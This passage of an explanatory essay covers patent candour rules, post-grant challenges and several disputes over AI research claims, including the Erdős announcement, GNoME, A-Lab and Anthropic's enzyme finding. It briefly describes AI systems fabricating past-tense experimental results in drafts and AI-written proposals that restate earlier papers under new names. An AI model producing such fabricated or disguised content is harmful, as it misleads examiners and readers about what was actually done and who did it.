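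Schindler's prediction is about speed. An agent that saves an examiner ten hours could make her decisions more accurate if she spent some of those hours on a deeper search. But if the office raises her output goal to match, she will have no more time to think about each application than she has now.

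## Candour, penalties and challenges after grant

An examiner with 20 hours and no laboratory usually knows less about an invention than the applicant, and often less than the applicant's competitors. To draw on what both know, patent law penalises applicants who deceive the office and lets outsiders object before or after the grant.

### What applicants have to tell the office

An American inventor signs an oath or declaration stating only a belief that he or she is the original inventor. A wilfully false statement can bring a fine or up to five years in prison.

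Rule 56, a USPTO regulation, requires inventors, their attorneys and anyone else substantively involved in an application to disclose whatever they know that is material to whether the claims are patentable. The duty lasts until the patent issues. A chemist who knows of an old paper describing her molecule must disclose it, but the rule does not require her or anyone else to search for such material.

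An applicant who deceives the patent office commits what American courts call inequitable conduct. A court can then refuse to enforce the whole patent, including claims the deception did not affect.

The leading case is *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), about Abbott's patent on strips that test blood for glucose without a protective membrane. An earlier Abbott patent had called such a membrane optional but preferable. Abbott told the EPO that this passage clearly made the membrane optional, but later told the USPTO that a skilled reader would have understood it to require one for whole blood. Abbott did not show the USPTO its EPO submissions. A California judge held the patent unenforceable.

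The Federal Circuit used the case to make such findings much harder. As Noonan (2011) summarises the new test, a withheld document is material only if the office would have refused the claim had it known about the document. The challenger must also prove a specific intent to deceive, by clear and convincing evidence. Courts may no longer use strong evidence of materiality to make up for weak evidence of intent.

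Chief Judge Randall Rader wrote that litigants had "overused" the doctrine "to the detriment of the public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *The Increased Need for Experts in the Wake of the Federal Circuit* (2011). He cited an estimate that 80% of infringement cases included the accusation. Fear of the accusation also led applicants to submit large numbers of marginal documents, which take up the few hours an examiner has for reading.

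The four dissenting judges agreed with most of the decision but, as Noonan explains, wanted Rule 56 to remain the measure of materiality. The majority's test gives a dishonest applicant a fairly good chance of avoiding the penalty. He usually escapes it if the document he hid would not have defeated the claim. Even if it would have, he loses the rest of his patent only if someone finds the document and proves what he intended.

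The court made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, according to Mondaq's *TheraSense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson & Co*. A challenger who proves such misconduct need not show that the office would have refused the claim. Challengers can still meet the stricter test. When the Federal Circuit sent the case back, the California judge applied it and again found that Abbott had deceived the office.

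### When the information comes from a model

Suppose the chemist asks a model whether anyone has already made molecule A, and the model finds a 2009 thesis that describes the molecule. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (an IDS is the form for submitting prior art), argues that such an exchange can create a duty to disclose because of the information the applicant receives, not because AI was involved. If the chemist reads the thesis and sees that it matters, she must send it to the patent office, just as she would if a colleague had mentioned it.

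If the model returns 300 documents and she opens ten, she doesn't know what the other 290 contain, and Rule 56 covers only what people know. An AI agent that searches and drafts on its own could widen this gap, because it might find the thesis, wrongly rank it as irrelevant and leave it out of its summary. The duty falls on individuals, so it would not cover a thesis that none of them had heard of. A court might treat a deliberate decision not to look as deception, but the challenger would need strong evidence of why she didn't look.

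A model can also make up a result. Suppose it drafts an example stating in the past tense that A blocked the protein in cell cultures, when nobody has run the experiment. If the chemist knows this and files the example anyway, she commits fraud, and a court could well treat it as egregious misconduct. If she doesn't notice, the example misleads the examiner just as badly, but she did not intend to deceive anyone, and under *Therasense* even gross negligence does not satisfy the intent requirement.

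The USPTO told practitioners in April 2024 that whoever signs a document must first make a reasonable inquiry, and that simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy does not meet this requirement. An attorney who ignores this risks sanctions, but the patent could still survive unless a challenger defeats it on another ground, such as enablement. Careless use of a model is therefore less dangerous to the patent than dishonest use, and a challenger may need the chemist's logs to tell which occurred.

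### China's rules on abnormal filings

American law relies on someone to prove deception, whereas China's patent office, CNIPA, can demand an explanation from an applicant while the application is pending. Its current regulation, in force since 20 January 2024, lists eight kinds of "abnormal" filing. They include fabricated experimental data, simple combinations of features from other inventions, and multiple applications from someone who does no real research and cannot explain them.

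The third kind is an application whose inventive content is "primarily randomly generated through computer technologies or the like", as translated in China IP Law Update's *China Updates Regulations Against Applying for Abnormal Patent Applications* (2023). CNIPA's 2017 version of this provision covered only multiple applications for randomly generated shapes, patterns or colours. The 2021 version added the content of inventions but still required several applications. Under the current text, one is enough. The older list still appears in English-language sources, such as China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025).

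The wording does not make clear what counts as random. It seems to cover a program like All Prior Art, which shuffles phrases from old patents. The chemist's model also uses chance when it generates structures, but she gave it a target and chose among the results, so her application looks more like directed research. Her position would be weaker if she filed on all 40 molecules without testing any.

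An examiner who suspects an abnormal filing, perhaps after a tip, can start a special examination and ask the applicant for an explanation and evidence. If the applicant misses the deadline without good reason, CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn. If the reply does not persuade the examiner, CNIPA rejects the application, and the applicant can ask for a re-examination. Applicants may also face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. CNIPA can withhold fee reductions, publish the applicant's name and enter the case in a national credit database, and the applicant can lose subsidies already paid. Subsidies and official targets had given many people a reason to file worthless applications.

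CNIPA identified almost a million abnormal applications in 2022. Such applications still made up roughly 10% of filings in 2025, according to National Law Review (2026). These figures cover all eight kinds of abnormal application, so they don't show how many inventions a computer generated at random. Many applicants withdraw when CNIPA questions them, so CNIPA never decides whether its suspicion was right.

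Much of the enforcement targets the agencies that file applications for clients. In one group of cases, three firms had paid qualified agents for the use of their names and then signed applications without the agents' consent. National Law Review reports that the firms filed and later withdrew more than 600 irregular applications. *CNIPA March 2026 Press Conference* (China IP Law Update, 2026) describes a campaign by CNIPA and the Ministry of Public Security that included stricter checks on inventors' identities. These checks can expose a made-up inventor, but they can't show whether a real person named as the inventor merely pasted in a model's answer.

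On 31 March 2026 CNIPA warned against using AI agents such as OpenClaw to draft patent applications. It was concerned about leaks of confidential technology, hallucinated content and bad-faith filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Warns Against Using AI Agents Including OpenClaw in Drafting Patent Application* (2026).

### Help from strangers before the grant

Outsiders can send the EPO observations on any published application. They pay no fee, may stay anonymous and do not become parties to the case, so they cannot argue with the applicant's reply. The United States has allowed similar submissions since 2012, but they must arrive within a limited period and briefly explain why each document matters.

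The USPTO tried a more ambitious version with New York Law School from 2007. In the Peer-to-Patent trial, applicants volunteered their software and computing patent applications for public review, and anyone could discuss them online and suggest prior art. More than 2,000 people registered in the first year and submitted 173 documents on 40 applications. Examiners used those documents to reject claims in nine of the first 23 office actions.

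That is a good result for outside volunteers, particularly in software, where much of the prior art is in manuals and old code that examiners have trouble searching. It doesn't show how many bad patents the trial prevented, because the examiners might have found equivalent documents themselves. Applicants also chose whether to take part, and those with dubious applications had little reason to. A second trial in 2010 and 2011 covered more technologies, but the office did not make the website a permanent part of examination.

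Enthusiasts may enjoy searching, but a competitor that already has the decisive document may prefer to withhold it from the patent office. If the competitor submits it during examination, the applicant can amend the claim to avoid it, or the examiner may misread it and grant the patent anyway. The document would then be less useful in court, because the U.S. Supreme Court has said that evidence the office never considered may carry more weight. By submitting it, the competitor also alerts the applicant that someone is interested in the invention, which explains the appeal of anonymity.

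### The rival who read the waste patent

A competitor has a stronger motive to challenge a patent once it has been granted. During the EPO's nine-month opposition period, it can attack the patent for lack of novelty or inventive step, for an inadequate description, or for content added after filing. In recent years third parties have opposed only about 2 to 3% of the EPO's patents. Very roughly, the patent is revoked in a third of decided cases, narrowed in a third, and left unchanged in a third.

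Hitachi Zosen Inova, a Swiss company that builds waste incineration plants, opposed Ebara's patent on estimating the composition of waste from photographs. A broad patent on using machine learning to analyse a waste pit could have blocked the company's own products. The company also knew enough about the field to attack the details. According to the EPO Boards of Appeal decision, it raised the objection to Ebara's all-purpose formula. It also suggested that the claimed "value" might equally flag objects that should never enter an incinerator, which helped to show how broad the claim was.

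The company lost before the opposition division in November 2023 and won on appeal two years later. If it had withdrawn its appeal during that time, perhaps in return for a cheap licence, the case would have ended and the patent would have remained in force against everyone else. Any machine-learning engineer could have seen the flaw in the published text, but few engineers outside the waste business had a reason to read it.

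### American review, and who may ask for it

The main American procedure is inter partes review, which Congress created in 2011. A challenger petitions the USPTO's appeal board and must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. If the office institutes the review, three judges conduct a trial on paper, hold a hearing, and normally decide within a year. The challenger has to show only that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable, a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence required in court.

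In inter partes review, a petitioner can argue only that a claim is not new or is obvious, and only from patents and printed publications. A petitioner could not have used it against Ebara's patent, because that patent's defect was an inadequate description. Post-grant review, a separate American procedure, does allow a challenge on that ground, but the challenger must file within nine months of the grant. Neither inter partes review nor a European opposition allows a challenger to argue that a machine made the invention.

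Since early 2025 the office has made reviews harder to get. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* (2026) describes how the acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, withdrew guidance that had limited denials for reasons other than the merits, then began deciding herself whether to deny reviews on such grounds. One new ground was that a patent had been in force long enough for its owner to have "settled expectations". In October 2025 her successor, John Squires, took over every decision on whether to institute a review, as the law firm Knobbe Martens reported. In March 2026 he added factors favouring American manufacturing and small businesses.

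The share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in fiscal year 2024 to 42% in the part of fiscal year 2026 covered by Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. The number of petitions also fell sharply at the end of 2025. Some challengers switched to ex parte reexamination, in which an examiner reconsiders the patent and the challenger has little further involvement. According to Law360's *As IPRs Wane, Patent Reexam Route Offers Promise And Peril*, the office has been accepting a declining share of reexamination requests too.

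The office has since relaxed its approach somewhat. *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026) gave the decision on the merits back to the board's judges from 16 November. Squires can still refuse a petition for policy reasons before the judges see it. The office refused about 60% of petitions on such grounds in June 2025, when Stewart was acting director, and Squires refused 15% in September 2026. He attributes the fall to petitioners adapting to the office's criteria. That is plausible, but it also means the 15% leaves out everyone who gave up on filing.

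A stricter rule is still pending. The office proposed it in October 2025, and a White House agency was reviewing it a year later, after dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. The proposed rule would:

- require a challenger to give up novelty and obviousness arguments elsewhere once a review begins;
- bar a review if a court, a trade tribunal or the office has already upheld the claims;
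- bar a review if a parallel case will probably decide validity first.

The director could make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances.

### Harassment or a second look

The best argument for the rule is that a patent owner may have to win the same dispute repeatedly. C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the change, says that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same challenger disputes validity, and that 54% of petitions target a patent that faces more than one. A failed petition doesn't stop a different company from filing another. Defending an electronics or computing patent through the hearing costs a median of $350,000. Three defences would therefore cost about $1 million, which a large company can afford but a start-up with one product may not survive.

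These figures are less damning than they look. Companies seldom spend money challenging a patent until its owner sues them, so one would expect most reviews to run alongside lawsuits. An owner who sues ten companies should expect more than one petition. The cost figures come from a survey with 22 to 28 respondents at each stage. C4IP also notes that small entities originally obtained 30% of the challenged patents, against 16% of comparable ones. This could mean large companies target small inventors, or that small inventors often sell their patents to firms that sue.

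The main objection to the rule is that it would treat one failed challenge as proof that a patent is sound. The first challenger may have searched badly or run out of money. If a second company then finds the thesis that everyone missed, it would normally have to use it in court, where the standard of proof is higher. The timing is also awkward because the office is hurrying to clear its backlog. Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls* describes a September 2026 hearing at which Squires faced questions about whether the office had sacrificed quality for speed.

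Limiting the number of petitions from one company seems easier to defend than barring an unrelated challenger because someone else lost. Having fewer reviews will also leave the office with fewer lessons for its examiners. Squires and Duffy describe a programme that passes on lessons from the reviews, with more than 4,200 hours of live training so far. Of the examiners who took part, 86% said it helps in their daily work, though the memo does not report whether they make fewer mistakes.

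### When nobody objects

A challenge after grant works when someone understands the technology, has a forum that will hear the objection, can pay for the challenge, and would gain enough from winning to make it worthwhile. Hitachi Zosen Inova met all four conditions.

The last two can be put in numbers. Let L be what a patent will cost a company if it stands, q the chance that the office institutes a review, and p the chance of then winning. In C4IP's figures for electronics and computing, a party's median cost is $150,000 through the filing of the petition and another $200,000 through the hearing. A challenge is worth its expected cost only if

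L > (150,000 + 200,000q) / (qp).

Assuming a 70% chance of winning, the threshold is about $600,000 at the 2024 institution rate of 68%, and about $800,000 at a rate of 42%. A demand for $50,000 is far below either figure, so the company will normally pay even if it is confident that the patent is invalid. Some owners make a business of this by sending the same demand to many companies.

Suppose an owner asks 20 companies for $50,000 each. Together they have $1 million at stake, which would justify a challenge, but each would rather let another company pay for it. They could share the cost or join a group that challenges patents for its members. But American petitioners must name everyone with a real stake in the petition, including companies that would rather stay anonymous. In January 2026, China also ended "straw man" requests, in which one person files on behalf of a hidden challenger.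 The EPO generally still allows them. Naming challengers makes it easier to stop one company from challenging a patent repeatedly under different names, but it also discourages small companies that fear retaliation.

The people with the strongest reason to object to a patent sometimes have no commercial stake in it. Médecins du Monde, a medical charity, opposed a European patent on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 2015 because of the drug's price, and the EPO narrowed the patent. In the United States, such groups can challenge a patent at the USPTO but may be unable to appeal if they lose. Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit group, challenged a patent on human embryonic stem cells there and lost. In 2014 the Federal Circuit refused to hear its appeal because the patent had not caused the group any concrete injury.

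Competitors can also have reasons to keep quiet. A company that has taken a cheap licence may be glad that the patent keeps others out. If two drug companies patent molecules from generative models, each may hesitate to argue that the other's molecules were obvious to anyone with such a model, because it could lose its own patents if that argument succeeded.

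## Judging AI research results: are they new, do they hold, and whose are they?

Most AI research results reach the public in a paper or a company announcement, before any patent examiner has searched for earlier work or looked for gaps in the description. Other researchers check the results, usually unpaid and only if a result interests or annoys them. They ask much the same questions as an examiner, but they can also repeat a calculation, reanalyse the data or recognise their own work.

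### Ten problems that already had answers

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks them, and it listed these ten as open.

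Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (2025). On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, unknown to him, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

The only dispute was over who had found the solutions. Weil had treated one expert's failure to find a paper as proof that no paper existed, and it is easy to make the same mistake when a patent examiner's search finds nothing. The error came to light within days because the announcement referred to a public list, and the person who kept the list saw the announcement. A similar error about an obscure question in polymer chemistry might have gone unnoticed for years.

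Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, defended the literature search as useful in itself. He had a point, since an examiner with ten hours to search would want a tool that finds a paper a specialist has missed.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. R&D World reports that GPT-5.2 Pro helped disprove a conjecture, Problem 397, in January 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao verified the result, and there is also a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. These checks establish that the disproof is correct, but someone still has to search the literature to find out whether the conjecture had been disproved before.

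### Experts told to look for copying

Weil's mistake was easy to correct because GPT-5 had supplied the earlier papers. A model that presents an old idea in new words and cites nothing is harder to catch. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for such cases in 50 documents on AI research, all written by language models. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the idea to the finished manuscript. Four were showcase proposals from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a lightly modified version of Si's method.

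In Si's study, expert reviewers had rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. They were scoring novelty and feasibility and had no reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to search for the source. The experts scored each document on a five-point scale.

| What the expert found | Documents |
|---|---|
| The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 |
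| Much of the method combines two or three earlier papers | 9 |
| Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 |
| Very slight resemblance to earlier papers | 14 |
| Completely original | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted the first two rows as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to ask whether they agreed. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached.

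Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 documents that earlier researchers had chosen as showcases. That is 36% of the showcases, compared with 19% of the fresh proposals. The samples are too small to conclude that showcases are worse, but they clearly weren't free of this problem.

One showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", describes a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. Each of its steps corresponds to one in a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who confirmed the match. The proposal calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Si's reviewers had read the proposal and missed the resemblance. Such renaming can hide a match from a keyword search, just as calling a plant pot a "root-zone containment vessel" does, though nobody has shown that the concealment was intentional.

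The 24% is hard to interpret because the study did not include human-written proposals, so it can't show whether experts with the same instructions would have found just as much borrowing in those. People told to presume plagiarism will also tend to find it. The source authors lowered the score by two points or more in four cases, which suggests the experts overstated some of the borrowing, and the source authors may themselves have been inclined to see their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

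Whether the model had copied wouldn't matter to a patent examiner. A step-by-step match with one earlier paper would count against novelty, and a mix of two or three papers might make the idea obvious. This study is better evidence about novelty than about plagiarism, because it measured similarity but the source of that similarity is only an inference.

Software did poorly at the same task. In Si's method, a model searches a database of papers and discards any proposal too similar to one it finds. This step removes only about 1% of proposals, and every document with a top score had passed a check of this kind.

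Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals and tested whether tools could detect the copying. Given both the disguised version and its source, Claude detected the copying 88.8% of the time and GPT-4o 89.0%. When the models had to find the source in the database themselves, the rates fell to 51.3% and 68.5%. Assuming the models judged the papers they found as accurately as the ones they were given, Claude's search found the right source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 disguised papers they were tested on.

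All the test items were copies, so a tool that labelled everything as plagiarism would have scored 100%. The models are also more than two years old, and newer ones would probably search much better. The finding that the search was the hard part is likely to last. Ecolab's application had the same problem at the EPO, where the examiners had searched for a pump in the software class.

### Crystals that exist in a database

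A copied idea may at least work, but AI systems in materials science have proposed hundreds of thousands of compounds that nobody has made. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced the largest set in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). Their system, GNoME, generated candidate crystals by altering known ones and trying new chemical formulas. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and a slower physics calculation checked the promising ones. The researchers then added the results to the network's training data.

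GNoME searched for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known substances, made of the same elements in the same proportions, has lower energy. Suppose a candidate has an energy of −2.00 units per atom and the best competing mixture has −1.95, so the candidate is stable by 0.05. If someone later finds a competitor at −2.03, the candidate no longer counts as stable, even though its own energy hasn't changed.

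Whether a structure counts as stable depends on how complete the list of competing structures is, much as a finding of novelty depends on the search. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. About 381,000 remained once the researchers also compared them with one another.

As evidence that the predictions were sound, the DeepMind team pointed out that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures. This supports the method, but DeepMind can't call those 736 materials new, since somebody else had already made them. They amount to about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted structures.

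In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Some entries contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes a practical use hard to imagine. Many others were trivial variations on known compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the entries materials, because chemists normally reserve that word for substances with a demonstrated use.

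The two chemists thought the formulas were mostly credible and did not say the calculations were wrong. They expected a list this long to contain some striking compounds, though they hadn't come across any. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed again to the hundreds of predicted compounds that others had made in the laboratory.

Both sides can be right, because DeepMind had shown that its system predicts low-energy structures well, while Cheetham and Seshadri were asking whether the entries would pass something closer to a patent examiner's tests. R&D World mentions Stanford's "Virtual Lab", in which AI agents designed 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Two of them bound better to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. That is far fewer than DeepMind's 381,000 entries, but both nanobodies had passed a test.

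### The laboratory that marked its own work

*Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, on the same day as the GNoME paper. Their A-Lab is what King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls a self-driving laboratory, a system that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set field. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

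For each target, software trained on published papers proposed a recipe. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Other software compared the measured pattern with the one expected from the target and estimated what fraction of the powder was the target. If the estimate was less than half, the system tried another recipe.

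In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) rechecked the X-ray analysis by hand. The group included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London. They examined 43 products, two more than the headline figure, because the A-Lab team had counted two more successes after adjusting its software. They concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials.

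Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that about two thirds of the products were probably already-known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. In a predicted crystal with two metals, each metal occupies its own positions in a regular pattern, whereas in the disordered version the metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The two versions produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, except that the ordered one should show some extra peaks, often faint. For other products, the software had fitted the data badly, or the compound was already in the literature.

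Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could do a better analysis than the software, but he maintained that the laboratory had shown what it set out to show. His defence is fair for the robotic work, since the robots turned recipes into powders around the clock with little help, but it gives less support to the title's claim that the materials were "novel".

This failure is hard to classify. A chemist could follow the recipes, and they produced a substance. But a patent claim to the ordered compound would have had trouble with enablement, because it seems the recipe didn't make that compound, and a claim to the disordered one would have failed for lack of novelty. The A-Lab's software checked for the expected compound, found a pattern that was close enough, and recorded a success. A chemist who knew the literature on disordered crystals would have asked what else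 could produce the same peaks.

Leeman and colleagues criticized the A-Lab results using the data that Szymanski and colleagues had published and their own knowledge of which peaks it should contain. If the A-Lab team had published only its success rate, the critics would have had to make the compounds themselves.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof completely. If a proof is written for Lean, a small program called the kernel tests it step by step and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is, whether a person or a machine wrote it, or whether anyone finds it illuminating.

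In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, each with a Lean version, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s.

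Nobody has to understand every line of these files to know that the theorems are true. The check gives a much stronger guarantee than a patent, which shows only that an examiner found no sufficient reason to refuse it. Anyone with a computer can also rerun the check without trusting the people who ran it first.

People still have to confirm what the theorem says. Fermat's Last Theorem states that if n is a whole number greater than 2, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c for which

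aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

Suppose someone carelessly formalised Fermat's Last Theorem as "no single choice of a, b and c satisfies the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for every n greater than 2". This looks similar to the theorem, but its proof takes two lines. Dividing by cⁿ gives (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ = 1. Both fractions are less than 1, so both terms shrink towards zero as n grows, and their sum can't stay at 1. Lean would correctly accept that proof, because it proves the statement as written.

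Mistakes that make a statement too strong are usually noticed. If the author forgot to require positive numbers, the theorem would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no valid proof could exist. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous because the statement can still be proved, so the error can go unnoticed.

A reader can check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a minute, since it involves only whole numbers, powers and addition. The statement of VP ≠ VNP takes longer to check. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which for the two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Computers can work out the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the matrix. According to the theorem, this is impossible for the permanent.

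To state this in Lean, someone has to define a circuit (a sequence of additions and multiplications), its size, and what it means for that size to grow slowly. If the definition didn't let a circuit reuse an intermediate result, the theorem would have the same name but rule out only a weaker kind of computation. A specialist therefore has to read the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proof. It helps that rival companies have produced two formal versions, because someone could check in Lean whether their statements are equivalent.

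This kind of mismatch occurred in late 2025, when Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős Problem 124. Erdős had stated the problem in more than one way, and the formal statement followed a version that lacked a condition. That version follows fairly easily from a known theorem. The proof was correct, but it left the harder version open.

Readers also need to check that the author hasn't added an unproved assumption. Lean lets an author add axioms or use a placeholder for a missing part of a proof, but it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this check takes seconds.

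Lean doesn't check whether a proof is new. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's theorem in 1995, and Lean would accept a copy of it, a variant or an entirely different proof. The new part in September 2026 was the formal version. There is reason to believe the VP ≠ VNP result is new because the problem is famous, and specialists who had worked on it for more than 40 years are unlikely to have overlooked a published solution. A solution to a minor Erdős problem is easier to overlook, which may explain why Weil's ten already had answers in the literature.

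Few inventions can be verified with the certainty of a formal proof. A proof checker can verify that a formula follows from its premises, but not that a molecule blocks a protein in living cells.

### The enzyme and the unpublished notes

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had opened its own biology laboratory that spring. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the finding came "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

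*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agent sessions ran for some 21 hours. They produced 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the top candidates sat next to an unusual row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic compared the finding to CRISPR because biologists first noticed CRISPR as a row of odd repeats too.

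The comparison doesn't extend to the system's function, which nobody knows yet. Yoon and colleagues found that a virus infecting *Staphylococcus* bacteria copies the repeats into large amounts of RNA, but they had not shown that the enzyme is active. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so only the repeats and a partner gene beside the enzyme's gene were new.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who studied these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, recognised the finding. He told The New York Times that his team had worked on the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year (story carried in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The team had not published its findings. Its members had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared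 unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. In October Mestre told CNN that Anthropic had reported "essentially the same finding" as his team. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested.

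The two accounts are compatible on most points. Mestre's team could have seen the repeats first, and Claude could still have found them without his notes, since the DNA sequences were in databases that both could search. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". If several laboratories had noticed them independently, one more independent discovery is not surprising. But his remark weakens the case that the finding was new.

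Anthropic has offered decent evidence that Claude could recognise the pattern by looking at the DNA. The session transcripts show Claude reading the sequence directly and remarking on the repeats, and the researchers found internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence can't exclude the possibility that something in the training data had made Claude more inclined to look there, because even in that case Claude could have found the repeats by reading the sequence.

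Anthropic holds most of the records that would settle the matter, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to confirm its denial. A more convincing test would be to give the same prompt to a model that Anthropic had finished training before Mestre's team shared anything about the repeats, and count how often it picked out the system. If the older model found it about as often as Mythos 5, leaked notes would not be needed to explain the discovery. If it never did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the older model might simply be less capable.

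How much people contributed is also unclear. The technical report describes a first phase without human intervention, which ended with written reports for human reviewers. In the second phase, the researchers directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. His remark is consistent with Mestre's suspicion, but also with the two phases described in the technical report.

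### Could anyone patent the discovery?

Patent law would treat this dispute differently than scientists do. Mestre's unpublished notes are not prior art, so they would not stop Anthropic's claim from being new, and sharing them privately with a chatbot probably wouldn't have made them public. But if he could prove that the idea had travelled from his team to Anthropic, the Anthropic scientists would not be the inventors, because someone who takes a complete idea from another person did not invent it. The outcome would then depend on tracing the idea's route, which nobody outside the company can do.

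Anthropic would have trouble naming an inventor even without Mestre. Its scientists gave Claude a goal and read the results, much like the chemist with molecule A. Stressing Claude's independence makes the scientists' claim to inventorship look weaker under the American conception test. If Mestre is right that people guided the search closely, a patent application would be stronger, but the announcement would be less impressive.

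Some biologists dispute that there was a discovery at all. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more favorable after reviewing Anthropic's report and thought the finding "merits further investigation".

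American patent law supports the sceptics' view here. In *In re Fisher* (2005), the Federal Circuit refused claims to five short pieces of maize DNA because the applicants did not know what the underlying genes did. Scientists could use the fragments for further research, but the court required a specific and practical benefit. The enzyme system is in a similar position until someone finds its function. The U.S. Supreme Court has since held that a naturally occurring stretch of DNA isn't patentable merely because someone has isolated it. A laboratory that turned the system into a working gene-editing tool could apply for a patent on the tool, and the people who did that work would have a better case for being its inventors.

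### A recipe that somebody had already published

The earlier work that posed a problem for OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks was public, not private as in the enzyme dispute. In February 2026 they described how GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory in Boston, had spent six months designing and running more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins. The best recipe cost 40% less than the previous benchmark, which came from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford.

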